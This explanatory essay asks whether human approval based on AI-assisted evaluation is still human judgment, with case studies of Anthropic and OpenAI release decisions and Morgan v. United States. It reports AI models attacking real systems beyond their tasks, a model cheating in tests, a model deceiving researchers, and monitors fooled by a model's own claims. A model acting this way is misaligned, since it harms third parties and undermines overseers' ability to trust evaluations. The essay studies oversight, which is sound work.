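# Whether human sign-off based on AI-assisted evaluation is still human judgment

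## The approval requirement and what AI evaluators do

In March 2024, about two dozen scientists and policy experts signed the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings Chinese and Western researchers together. The statement lists five things that no AI system should be able to do: copy or improve itself, seek power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, and deceive its designers or regulators. Only the first depends on permission. An AI system may copy or improve itself with "explicit human approval and assistance", and the same condition applies when it creates a new system at least as capable as itself.

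A rule like this relies heavily on the person who approves, and that person rarely tests the system alone. AI systems now run many of the tests, grade the results and write them up. Sometimes the system under review does part of this work. An authorised person then formally records their approval, which is called a sign-off. Whether that sign-off is still a human judgment is a new form of an old question. Courts, company boards and hospitals have all had to decide how much a signature should count when the signer relied on work done by another person or a machine.

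### What the Beijing statement leaves open

The signatories listed by IDAIS include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all Turing Award winners, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, also signed. Two other signatories, Zhang Peng, who runs the AI developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, came from companies that might one day need the approval. The statement is not binding, as the newsletter AI Safety in China noted at the time, so their signatures placed no duty on either company.

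The statement also does not specify who may give approval, what that person must have looked at, or whether one approval can cover a series of changes. "Assistance" suggests that people should take some part in making the change, but the signatories did not define that term. Elsewhere in the text they call for "automating model evaluation with appropriate human oversight", so they require human approval while also wanting machines to do more of the testing behind it. They put the burden of proof on developers. The statement from their next meeting, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, adds that developers must show their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines, but it does not specify what the authorities must do with that evidence.

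The gap had become more pressing by 2026. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) covers a post by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Clark wrote that AI systems might soon design and train more capable successors, so that each version of Claude, the company's model, could build the next "without human involvement". *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement, and sorts them partly by what the system improves. One of the four categories is the system's own evaluator.

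Politicians have responded with rules of a similar shape. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, has planned a US bill that at least names an approver. As Stan (2026) reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, it would ban models that recursively improve themselves until federal guardrails exist and an agency approves the activity. Independent auditors inside each leading lab would report to the agency, so the approving official would still depend on other people's work. More than twenty national and European leaders signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), under which AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They defined none of the three nouns. Three civil-society groups, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, in their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), complain that for now "the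 companies set, measure, and judge their own limits". (RSI is recursive self-improvement.)

### From test runs to a signature

Suppose a company's AI system has designed a change to how the company trains its next model. The company has trained a trial version with the change, and a manager must decide whether to adopt the change. Before she signs, the trial model goes through a chain of assessment, which runs from raw test results, through grading and summary, to the person who signs.

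Evaluation starts with running the model on tests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with set inputs and success criteria, and a trial as one attempt at it. Evaluators run several trials per task because a model's behaviour varies between runs. The paper defines the transcript as the complete record of a trial, including what the model wrote, which tools it used and what they returned, and the outcome as the state of the world (or of the test environment) afterwards. A booking agent may say at the end of its transcript that it has reserved a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. AI can be involved in the evaluation even at this stage, since many tests need a second model to play the user. Anthropic builds auditing agents in this way to stress-test its models, and its release decisions in 2026 rested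 partly on evidence its own models helped produce.

An evaluation with 400 tasks and ten trials of each produces 4,000 transcripts to grade. In the simplest arrangement, a large language model (LLM) receives each transcript with a rubric, a written list of what makes a result good or bad, and returns a score. Engineers call this "LLM-as-a-judge". *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments including the EU, defines automated evaluation as scoring "without direct human judgement of correctness for individual test items". A person may have written the rubric, but no person decides whether an individual transcript passes.

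The same guidance lists ways a model can get a high score without doing the task, such as looking up the answers online or removing the checks it was failing. Evaluators therefore also search the transcripts with programs called scanners. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes how it built AI-enabled scanners to find cheating in its own tests. A joint paper by CAISI, the UK's AI Security Institute and other evaluators, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), includes a scanner that checks whether a model recognised that it was being tested. An AI model reads the whole transcript and returns "yes", "no" or "unsure", with the suspicious passages and a note of whether the signs appeared only in the tested model's private reasoning.

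The next step is to summarize the results. *Transect* (2026), a tool for doing this, turns a long transcript into a navigable account with links to the original passages. For a batch of 4,000 transcripts, an analyst or another AI model would condense the scores and the scanner's findings into a few pages, which the manager would read before signing.

An AI evaluator is any AI system that tests, grades or summarises the behaviour of another AI system or of itself. An AI-assisted evaluation is an assessment in which AI evaluators did some or all of the work before a person saw the result. It can range from a single AI grader whose every verdict a person rechecks to a chain of AI evaluators with no human involved until sign-off.

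### How much of the evidence the signer sees

Reading all 4,000 transcripts at fifteen minutes each would take one person 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. Reading 40 would take ten hours and cover 1 percent of them.

If 20 of the 4,000 transcripts contain dangerous behaviour and the analyst picks 40 at random, each of the 20 has a 99 percent chance of being left out of the sample, and the chance that all of them are left out is about 0.99 to the power of 20, or 82 percent. Forty clean transcripts are also weak evidence about the rest, because even if 280 of the 4,000 were bad, a random 40 would include none of them roughly one time in twenty.

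In practice the analyst would probably start with the transcripts the scanner had flagged. Suppose the analyst reads all 30 flagged transcripts and 10 of the remaining 3,970. The flagged transcripts show how often the scanner raises a false alarm, but only the other 10 can show what it missed. If it missed 20 bad transcripts, the chance that those 10 include any of them is about 5 percent. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, discuss the same difficulty in hospitals, where AI models now grade notes written by other AI models. They recommend random review of unflagged cases, because an AI evaluator cannot flag failures it does not recognise. They also point out that a score used to choose which cases a clinician reviews has already shaped the result, even if the clinician makes every later decision.

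The manager is one step further removed from the transcripts than the analyst. She has a summary a few pages long, perhaps with quoted passages, and may not have read any transcript in full.

Even careful organisations can realistically expect people to read only some of the transcripts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science acknowledges that manual review is not always feasible at scale, and its solution is to check the AI scanners against human labels on a representative sample. Anthropic does not take a score at face value until someone has examined the test in detail and read some of the transcripts.

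### Fixed rules and interpretation

Parts of the chain need no AI evaluator because a fixed rule can check them. In one of Anthropic's examples, a customer-service agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. Ordinary code can check that the agent verified the customer's identity, that the refund went through and that it was no more than $100. Anthropic uses a model to grade whether the agent showed empathy. Abou Mrad and colleagues make the same distinction in medicine. A preset rule can verify the arithmetic of a dose, but it takes interpretation to decide whether a note captured what mattered in a visit, such as a drug that the patient stopped taking because of side effects.

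Scanners divide in the same way. *Transect* has "structural" scanners, which extract recorded information, and "judged" scanners, which call a language model to classify or rate behaviour. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* includes a scanner that finds every "command not found" error with a fixed text pattern, and another that detects refusals, which requires a model. In the sample output for the refusal scanner, an agent refuses in its third message but carries on with the task in its seventh, and the scanner labels this a partial refusal. A search for stock refusal phrases would have found the third message but missed that the agent later carried on.

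The difference matters to a signer because she can inspect a fixed rule once. If the rule is sound, 4,000 results follow from it mechanically, and anyone can run it again and get the same answers. Fixed rules can still be wrong. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, a test in which AI agents reproduce results from scientific papers. A researcher then found several faults in the test, including a rule that required 96.124991… and rejected 96.12. With the faults repaired and a less restrictive setup around the model, the score was 95 percent. But a person could find the error in that rule by looking at it and a few of the answers it had rejected.

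Reading an AI evaluator's instructions is not enough, because they do not determine its verdicts, which can differ between two runs on the same transcript. The evaluator may also have faults that nobody has looked for. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), tests written by the system under review can share that system's assumptions and errors.

Fixed rules can settle only some of the questions relevant to an approval. They can establish whether the trial model deleted a log file or opened a network connection without permission, but not whether it deleted the file to hide something. Much of what an approver wants to know about a self-designed change is of this second kind, and a company that tested only what rules can settle would miss it. The international guidance also warns that the decision to automate creates pressure to measure whatever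 machines can score easily instead of what evaluators set out to measure.

### Three tests of human approval

Possible accounts of what would make the manager's sign-off a human judgment fall into three groups, and each corresponds to something people already accept in ordinary life.

Under the **authority test**, approval is human if a person with the power to decide adopts the decision and answers for it. For example, a head teacher signs a timetable that her deputy built with scheduling software, without checking it room by room. The timetable is still hers because only she could put it into force, and the complaints go to her if two classes are booked into the same laboratory.

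The **own-consideration test** requires more involvement. Approval is human only if the person weighed the substance and could have decided otherwise. Suppose a father receives a consent form for a school climbing trip. He reads what the children will be doing, thinks about his daughter's asthma, rings the instructor and signs, though he could have said no. If he had signed the form unread along with everything else in her school bag, he would have been rubber-stamping, which means approving whatever he is given without considering it.

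Under the **justified-reliance test**, approval counts as human judgment if the person checked that they had good grounds for trusting the source they relied on. For example, a woman buying a house cannot tell rising damp from condensation, so she hires a surveyor. She checks his qualifications, makes sure the seller is not paying him, and asks two earlier clients whether his reports turned out to be right. Then she accepts his verdict on the damp without forming one of her own.

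A signature can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose company rules give the manager the decision and hold her responsible for it. She signs within two minutes because the summary recommends approval and she has never turned down a recommendation. Her signature passes the authority test and fails the other two.

Now suppose she spends an afternoon on the summary. She notices that the trial model refuses more requests than the old one, asks the analyst why, thinks about whether the gain is worth it, and approves. She could have decided otherwise, so her approval passes the own-consideration test, at least if reading a summary counts as weighing the substance. It fails the justified-reliance test because she never asked how anyone had checked the AI grader and so has no grounds of her own for trusting the figures.

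In the reverse case, she has good reasons to trust the evaluator but gives the particular change no thought. Before the tests begin, she studies how closely the evaluator matched human labels on several hundred transcripts and confirms that the system under review has no part in the grading. She then announces that she will sign any change that scores above a certain mark. When the change scores high enough, she signs without opening the summary. Abou Mrad and colleagues would say that the AI evaluator drove this change. On their account, an evaluator drives a change whenever its verdict is enough to bring the change about, even if a person carries it out, whereas a clinician who reviews the underlying case and decides what to fix is directing the repair.

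The analyst who read the 40 transcripts may have thought harder about the change than anyone else, but he has no power to approve it, so his signature would fail the authority test.

The own-consideration test is the hardest of the three to apply to a chain of assessment, because "the substance" could mean the transcripts, the grades or the summary. If a person must consider the transcripts themselves, almost nobody who signs off on a batch of 4,000 will pass. If the summary is enough, the manager passes after reading it carefully for an afternoon, even though an AI evaluator may have chosen every fact she considered.

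## Anthropic's release decisions in 2026, made on evidence its own models helped produce

In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the company's policy on catastrophic risks, were in much the same position as the manager. They had to decide whether to release a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and with what safeguards. The evidence included automated audits of thousands of transcripts, so they had to rely on how other people and AI systems, including Opus 4.6 itself, had interpreted those transcripts.

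### From the specialist teams to the chief executive

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the model, describes how the company assessed it. Three specialist teams (Bio, Cyber and the new Takeoff Intel) tested the model for dangerous abilities and summarised their findings in a Capabilities Report. A separate team, Alignment Stress Testing, wrote a critical review of that report. Both documents went to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, who made the final decision. The company also consulted outside experts on the results.

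The decision depended on two thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other, called AI R&D-4, is closer to the Beijing red line on self-improvement. A model crosses this threshold if it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The officers concluded that Opus 4.6 crossed neither, and Anthropic released it under a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3.

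This easily passes the authority test, because two identifiable people had the power to decide and used it. Unlike the manager, they also had a critique of the summary from people who had not written it. Whether they had good grounds for relying on the summary depends on the evidence behind it.

### A model that repaired its own tests

Anthropic disclosed in the system card that its staff had used Opus 4.6 "extensively", through its coding agent Claude Code, to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. It acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developers did not intend, could influence the system that measures it. It also warned that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

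Test code is normally one of the easier parts of an assessment process to check, as with the faulty rounding rule in CORE-Bench, but only if someone reads and understands the changes.

Anthropic gave two reasons for thinking the risk was small. It believed that models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

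The second reason is itself an evaluation result. Anthropic did not specify which tests the model had helped repair, but if they included the tests for misaligned goals, the company was trusting the tests partly because of their results. This would be circular validation, which means establishing that a source is reliable by relying on that source, or on others of the same unverified kind.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance, before any testing, that a model has dangerous goals, and that sound tests would expose such a model nine times out of ten. A clean result then lowers the chance to about 0.1 percent. Now suppose that a model with dangerous goals, given access to the test code, would manage to hide them half the time. A clean result then lowers the chance only to about 0.55 percent. The tests still reduce the risk, but the remaining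 risk is more than five times as high as in the first case.

Anthropic's other reason also relies partly on a model's work, though it looks more independent because it concerns how the company trains models, not how one model performed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, supports it with experience from earlier Claude models and an analysis of what training rewards. The company had judged the earlier models with similar kinds of tests, and it had used a language model to scan its training tasks for any that rewarded seeking power. According to the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the scan failed to run on 4 percent of the tasks. Anthropic's staff then checked that those tasks did not look worse than the rest.

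One way to avoid this circularity would be to show that Opus 4.6 could not have hidden bad goals even if it had them. Anthropic argued this in its separate Sabotage Risk Report, which assessed whether the model might undermine the company's work. METR agreed or mostly agreed with Anthropic's other three main claims, but recorded its view of this one as "Uncertain". The UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluation company Apollo Research also tested the model before release, and their tests help because they presumably did not run on code that Opus 4.6 had repaired.

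Anthropic's argument that the risk was small relied in part on the tests being sound, which was the point in question. Anthropic was probably still right, and none of this suggests that Opus 4.6 tampered with anything.

### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic had hoped to use benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks, to rule out that a model had reached the research threshold. By February this no longer worked, because Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores the company had set in advance as the limit for ruling this out easily. On one test, it more than doubled its usual performance when Anthropic ran it with an experimental scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and manages its work. The decision therefore rested mainly on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks, and on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that Opus 4.6 could fully automate an entry-level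 research or engineering job at the company.

METR pointed out that three people in the survey had first answered that this was likely with better scaffolding and tools, and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, but was unsure how much. If Anthropic followed up only with the people who had said yes, the follow-up could only reduce the number of yes answers.

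Even without the follow-up, a result of zero out of 16 would be weak evidence. If 17 percent of all staff believed the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about one time in twenty. Staff beliefs are also only an indirect measure of what a model can do.

When the automated tests stopped being informative, Anthropic relied on people's judgment instead, which was not obviously better evidence. In a note of 10 February, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and gave this as its reason for also publishing the Sabotage Risk Report.

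### What METR could see, and what it concluded

METR began its official review of that report on 11 February, after the release. Anthropic gave METR the full text, including five passages redacted from the public version, and a draft of the stress-testing team's own critique, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR considered the five redactions justified, although it thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of them. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review under the agreement. METR rephrased one minor point, and it wants future agreements to cover only redactions.

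Some of the answers to these questions changed METR's assessment. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

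METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, that the risk of a catastrophe caused by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". Its main objection was that the tests for misalignment might not be sensitive enough. The model could have recognised some of them as tests, and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. In its own measurements, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against five for its predecessor, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. It recommended that Anthropic use several different language models for important reviews and have people verify the AI's judgments.

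METR also wrote that it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. The two officers could not have had this evidence when they decided to release the model.

The same problem was more serious in METR's next review, in May. It covered the five-page section of the February Risk Report on automated research and development (R&D), in which Anthropic rated the risk as very low. METR (2026) concluded that the section did not adequately support that rating. Anthropic had relied on an internal survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected to the argument as a whole, because AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it.

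METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any important field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that this agreement does not extend to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model.

By METR's account, the people who approved the R&D rating reached a conclusion that was probably true, but their evidence did not establish it. Under the justified-reliance test, an approver needs good grounds when signing, so evidence that arrived later cannot justify the approval.

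### A Claude model reviews the August Risk Report

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an unusual addition, a review written by Claude. Anthropic gave a copy of its model Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, then asked it whether the draft report misrepresented what the company knew, left anything out or redacted too much. The model had broader access to internal records than METR had in March, when METR worked from documents and answers that Anthropic provided.

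Mythos 5 reviewed Anthropic's assessment in 24 minutes. It began by declaring a conflict of interest, since it was "a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models". It described the material as candid and largely faithful to the record, but made three criticisms. First, one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Second, Anthropic's argument relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training that had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Third, Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that Mythos 5 rated among the most informative about how well Anthropic's models are aligned, when it could have published an abstract version.

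Anthropic printed the review and called its criticisms fair. It wrote that the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but it published the report anyway. Readers could therefore learn about the report's weaknesses from the review, but the review did little to correct them.

The criticisms are more useful than the praise because they are easier to check. Someone with access to Anthropic's records can look up the data mechanism to see whether it failed. To check that the draft was "largely faithful", they would have to go through the record again, which is the work Anthropic had given to Mythos 5.

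In the review, Mythos 5 also reported that senior staff had argued both for and against Anthropic's decision to raise its estimate of the risk from misalignment from very low to low. Anthropic wrote that its own arguments "likely still support" the lower rating, but that it chose the higher one because it had become less certain. This is some of the best public evidence that people at the company weighed the substance, since they did not simply adopt the rating that the written argument supported.

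Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic used an AI evaluator to select which transcripts people would read. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on its models, and contractors had about 133 million exchanges in that time. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message that people sent, and that it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to elicit harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 chosen at random from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

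If all 92 came from the flagged set, as seems likely, they could not show what Sonnet 5 had missed. Anthropic wrote that finding this gap made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about. It also revised its February assessment of the risk from very low to low, because in February nobody had considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk.

### Break-ins that nobody noticed

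Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during its cybersecurity tests. In each, the company told a model that it was in a simulation with no internet access and asked it to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. An outside partner had built the test environments and mistakenly left them connected to the internet. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used login details from one of them to enter a real company's database.

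Anthropic found the first three incidents in July by searching about 141,000 test runs. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the company ran this search only after a separate incident at OpenAI. The search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts. When staff collected transcripts for METR in August, they found a fourth incident, from January. In that case, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

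The month before the two officers approved Opus 4.6, an early version had attacked real targets during one of Anthropic's routine pre-release tests. Anthropic had the transcript, but nobody had noticed the attack. METR had little chance of finding it either, because it had reviewed Anthropic's written case and not the full set of transcripts. If the officers had known, they might still have approved the release, because the fault lay partly in the test environment and Anthropic could have trained the behaviour out of the final version. But they would have faced a different decision, as Anthropic raised its risk rating when it did learn of incidents like this one.

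A fixed rule that checked the network logs for outgoing traffic could have detected the connection itself without an AI evaluator. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked whether anyone had collected those logs and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. The office also complained that Anthropic had not answered an earlier question about whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before 23 July.

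After the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Reviewing them at fifteen minutes each would have taken a person about 2.3 million hours, or more than a thousand working years, so Anthropic could not realistically have used people. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but four is a small number, and a search that caught only 70 percent of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time.

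There is also some evidence that Claude can miss cases of this kind. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors accepted this claim.

Anthropic had made a similar mistake in July, when it announced that the models appeared to attack real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew this explanation after further experiments. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It also acknowledged that its pre-release audits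 had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for these behaviours and agreed to give METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

### Who must approve now

Anthropic rewrote its policy in late February, after the Opus 4.6 decision. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it. They also decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for "any downstream deployment or development plans".

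They must afterwards inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose some of the board's members. A report needs approval from both only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other companies already create.

The approval procedure does not specify what the two officers must read or how much of the evidence a person must have checked. Outside review is required only if a report both covers models that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research and leaves important information out of its public version. The trust has also been able to demand a review since April, but thezvi notes that it did not demand one for the August report. The policy lets outside reviewers publish anything except confidential information, a clear improvement on the veto Anthropic held in March.

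The policy addresses the possibility that AI has produced the evidence. Anthropic writes that once models can automate research, they "might be responsible for much of the research and analysis" behind a risk assessment, and might also be good at deceiving people. The policy recommends that developers then meet very high standards of evidence and consider whether AI systems have manipulated it. However, this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic explicitly does not promise to follow it on its own. It also applies only above a threshold that Anthropic believes its models have not reached, although Opus 4.6 was already repairing its own tests in February.

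A rule on self-improvement would also have to cover models that a company never releases, since these can help build their successors. The August report disclosed one such model, which Anthropic calls Model 2. It is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and The Next Web reports that it had not been through the full set of pre-release tests. If Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of this kind than any it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, so it may be using the model before anyone outside the company can read about those risks.

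In a later system card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic (2026) kept its higher rating for misalignment risk. It also rated the risk from automated AI research as low, reasoning that the model remained well below the company's human researchers. This time it could cite METR's own testing in support.

### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

All these Anthropic decisions ended in approval, so it is hard to tell from outside whether the approvers would ever have refused. OpenAI provided a clearer case in September 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had fallen short on safety.

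OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that, in internal tests, the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond the tasks they gave it. The company had expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, so abandoning the launch probably had a commercial cost.

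This is good evidence that the people responsible for sign-off at a leading AI company can still refuse, and so could have decided otherwise, as the own-consideration test requires. But OpenAI's decision-makers knew about the deception because the tests had exposed it. When Anthropic's officers approved Opus 4.6, nobody had read the transcript containing the January break-in closely enough to report it to them.

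## Government officials who approve work done by others: from Morgan v. United States to FCC v. Consumers' Research

Government officials signed decisions based on other people's work long before AI companies did, and people who lost out often challenged those decisions in court. Judges in the United States and England have disagreed about how much an official must do personally before signing.

### Who set the stockyard rates

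In 1930 the US Secretary of Agriculture opened an inquiry into the fees that businesses known as market agencies charged to buy and sell livestock for clients at the Kansas City Stock Yards. Under the Packers and Stockyards Act of 1921, the Secretary could set maximum fees if he found the existing ones unreasonable, but only after a "full hearing". An examiner from the Department of Agriculture took the testimony. In March 1933 the Acting Secretary, Rexford Tugwell, heard the lawyers' oral arguments. In June Secretary Henry Wallace, who had taken office that March, after the testimony was over, signed an order that cut the fees.

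The agencies brought fifty suits, alleging that Wallace had not heard or read any of the evidence, had not read their briefs, and knew only what his staff had told him in private. The government's lawyers replied that courts should presume officials to be conscientious, and that an official only had to take full legal responsibility for the decision, which is more or less the authority test. They also warned that government might stop functioning if anyone could sue over how carefully an official had thought.

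A lower court struck out the allegations, but the U.S. Supreme Court restored them in *Morgan et al. v. United States et al* (1936) and sent the case back. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote, "The one who decides must hear." He used "hear" to mean considering the evidence and arguments, which could be in writing. The Department's division of the work troubled him. Tugwell had listened to the arguments but took no responsibility for the order. Wallace took responsibility for it but, if the allegations were true, had considered neither the evidence nor the arguments. If Tugwell had also made the order, the only question would have been whether Wallace could lawfully delegate the decision to him.

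Hughes insisted on this because courts treated the Secretary's findings of fact as final when he acted within his powers. Hughes argued that courts could do so only if they assumed the officer had looked at the evidence and conscientiously drawn his own conclusions from it. The same reasoning applies to anyone whose signature settles a question for other people. If a regulator stops asking about an AI-designed change once a manager has approved it, the regulator is assuming that the manager considered it.

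The order stated that it followed "careful consideration of the entire record". The U.S. Supreme Court refused to treat this statement as proof, because an official could then meet the requirement just by claiming to have met it.

Hughes accepted that assistants could make inquiries, an examiner could take evidence, and "competent subordinates" could sift and analyse it, but the Secretary then had to "consider and appraise" the evidence that justified his decision. Hughes did not specify how much of the original evidence the Secretary had to examine himself. The same question makes the own-consideration test hard to apply to a manager with a summary and 4,000 transcripts.

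### What the Secretary had actually read

The U.S. Supreme Court's second *Morgan v. United States* decision, from 1938, describes Wallace's later testimony about what he had done. The record contained about 10,000 pages of transcript and more than 1,000 pages of statistical exhibits. Reading the transcript alone at two minutes a page would have taken him about 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks, and he signed less than twelve weeks after the oral argument.

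He kept the record on his desk and read parts of it from time to time to get the general idea. He took home and read the agencies' briefs and the transcript of the oral argument. He also met several times with the Department's Solicitor and with officials from its Bureau of Animal Industry, which had drafted 180 findings for him to sign. He changed some of the rates and otherwise accepted the findings. When a lawyer asked whether the order was his independent conclusion, he said it was, then described it more exactly as his "own independent reactions" to the Bureau's findings.

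The justices did not object to how little of the record Wallace had read. They assumed that he understood the evidence well enough, and agreed with the government that a court should not probe his mental processes if he had given the hearing the law required. This is quite a low standard. A manager who spends an afternoon on a summary and questions the analyst has arguably done something similar. But unlike her, Wallace could compare two accounts of the evidence, because the agencies that opposed the order had written the briefs he took home.

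Wallace still lost. The Bureau that drafted the findings had also run the government's case against the agencies. Its officials discussed the draft with Wallace in private, and the agencies first saw it when the government served them with the final order. Hughes called this "a vital defect" and compared it to a judge letting the plaintiff's lawyer write the findings and then signing them without showing them to the other side, which some judges have done.

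The closest equivalent in AI evaluation is a system that helps write the assessment of itself. By the reasoning of the 1938 Morgan decision, reading such an assessment carefully and thinking about it is not enough, because nobody with a reason to object has had a chance to challenge it before it is signed. Anthropic's arrangements for Claude Opus 4.6 were better than Wallace's in this respect because a separate team criticised the Capabilities Report before the two officers decided. METR's review came too late to serve the same purpose.

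It is not entirely clear how far the decision also depended on what Wallace himself had read. When the U.S. Supreme Court refused the government's request for a rehearing, it gave a slightly different account of why he had lost, saying that he had not made the findings "upon his own consideration of the evidence". That fits poorly with the main opinion, in which Hughes saw no need to discuss how much evidence Wallace had examined. Unfairness to the agencies seems the better explanation, because Hughes spent most of his argument on it.

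### A duty that outsiders can seldom check

While the case went on, the agencies kept charging the old fees, and a court held the difference between the old and new fees, which grew to more than half a million dollars. To settle who should get the money, Wallace had to decide what fees would have been reasonable from 1933 to 1937. In 1939 he chose the new fees again. When the government asked the trial court to pay out the money under this order, the agencies contested the order, and the court let them question Wallace in person about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. They stressed that he had disregarded a memorandum in which one of his own officials raised points in their favour.

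In *United States et al. v. Morgan, Administratrix, et al* (1941), Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that this questioning should never have happened. Nobody may cross-examine a judge about how he reached a decision, and Frankfurter thought an official doing similar work deserved the same protection.

To uphold the new rates, as they did, the justices had to be satisfied that Wallace had considered how the market had changed since 1933. Frankfurter relied mainly on the documents. Wallace had admitted new evidence over the objection of the government's own lawyers, and his findings discussed the changes, such as the growing number of animals that arrived by truck. Justice Owen Roberts, dissenting, noted from the same findings that the rates were identical to those of 1933. Every finding about costs, with one immaterial exception, was also identical, "even to the fourth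 decimal place". Roberts thought it was plain that Wallace had not considered the changes.

Both readings are possible, because an official can reach the old answer either by thinking hard about the new evidence or by ignoring it. Questioning the official might help to show which happened, but the majority ruled that out for future cases. An official in Wallace's position has had a legal duty to consider the evidence since 1936, but since 1941 the people affected have rarely been able to find out whether he did. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the justices allowed questioning after a strong showing of bad faith, but outsiders seldom have evidence of bad faith before they can ask any questions.

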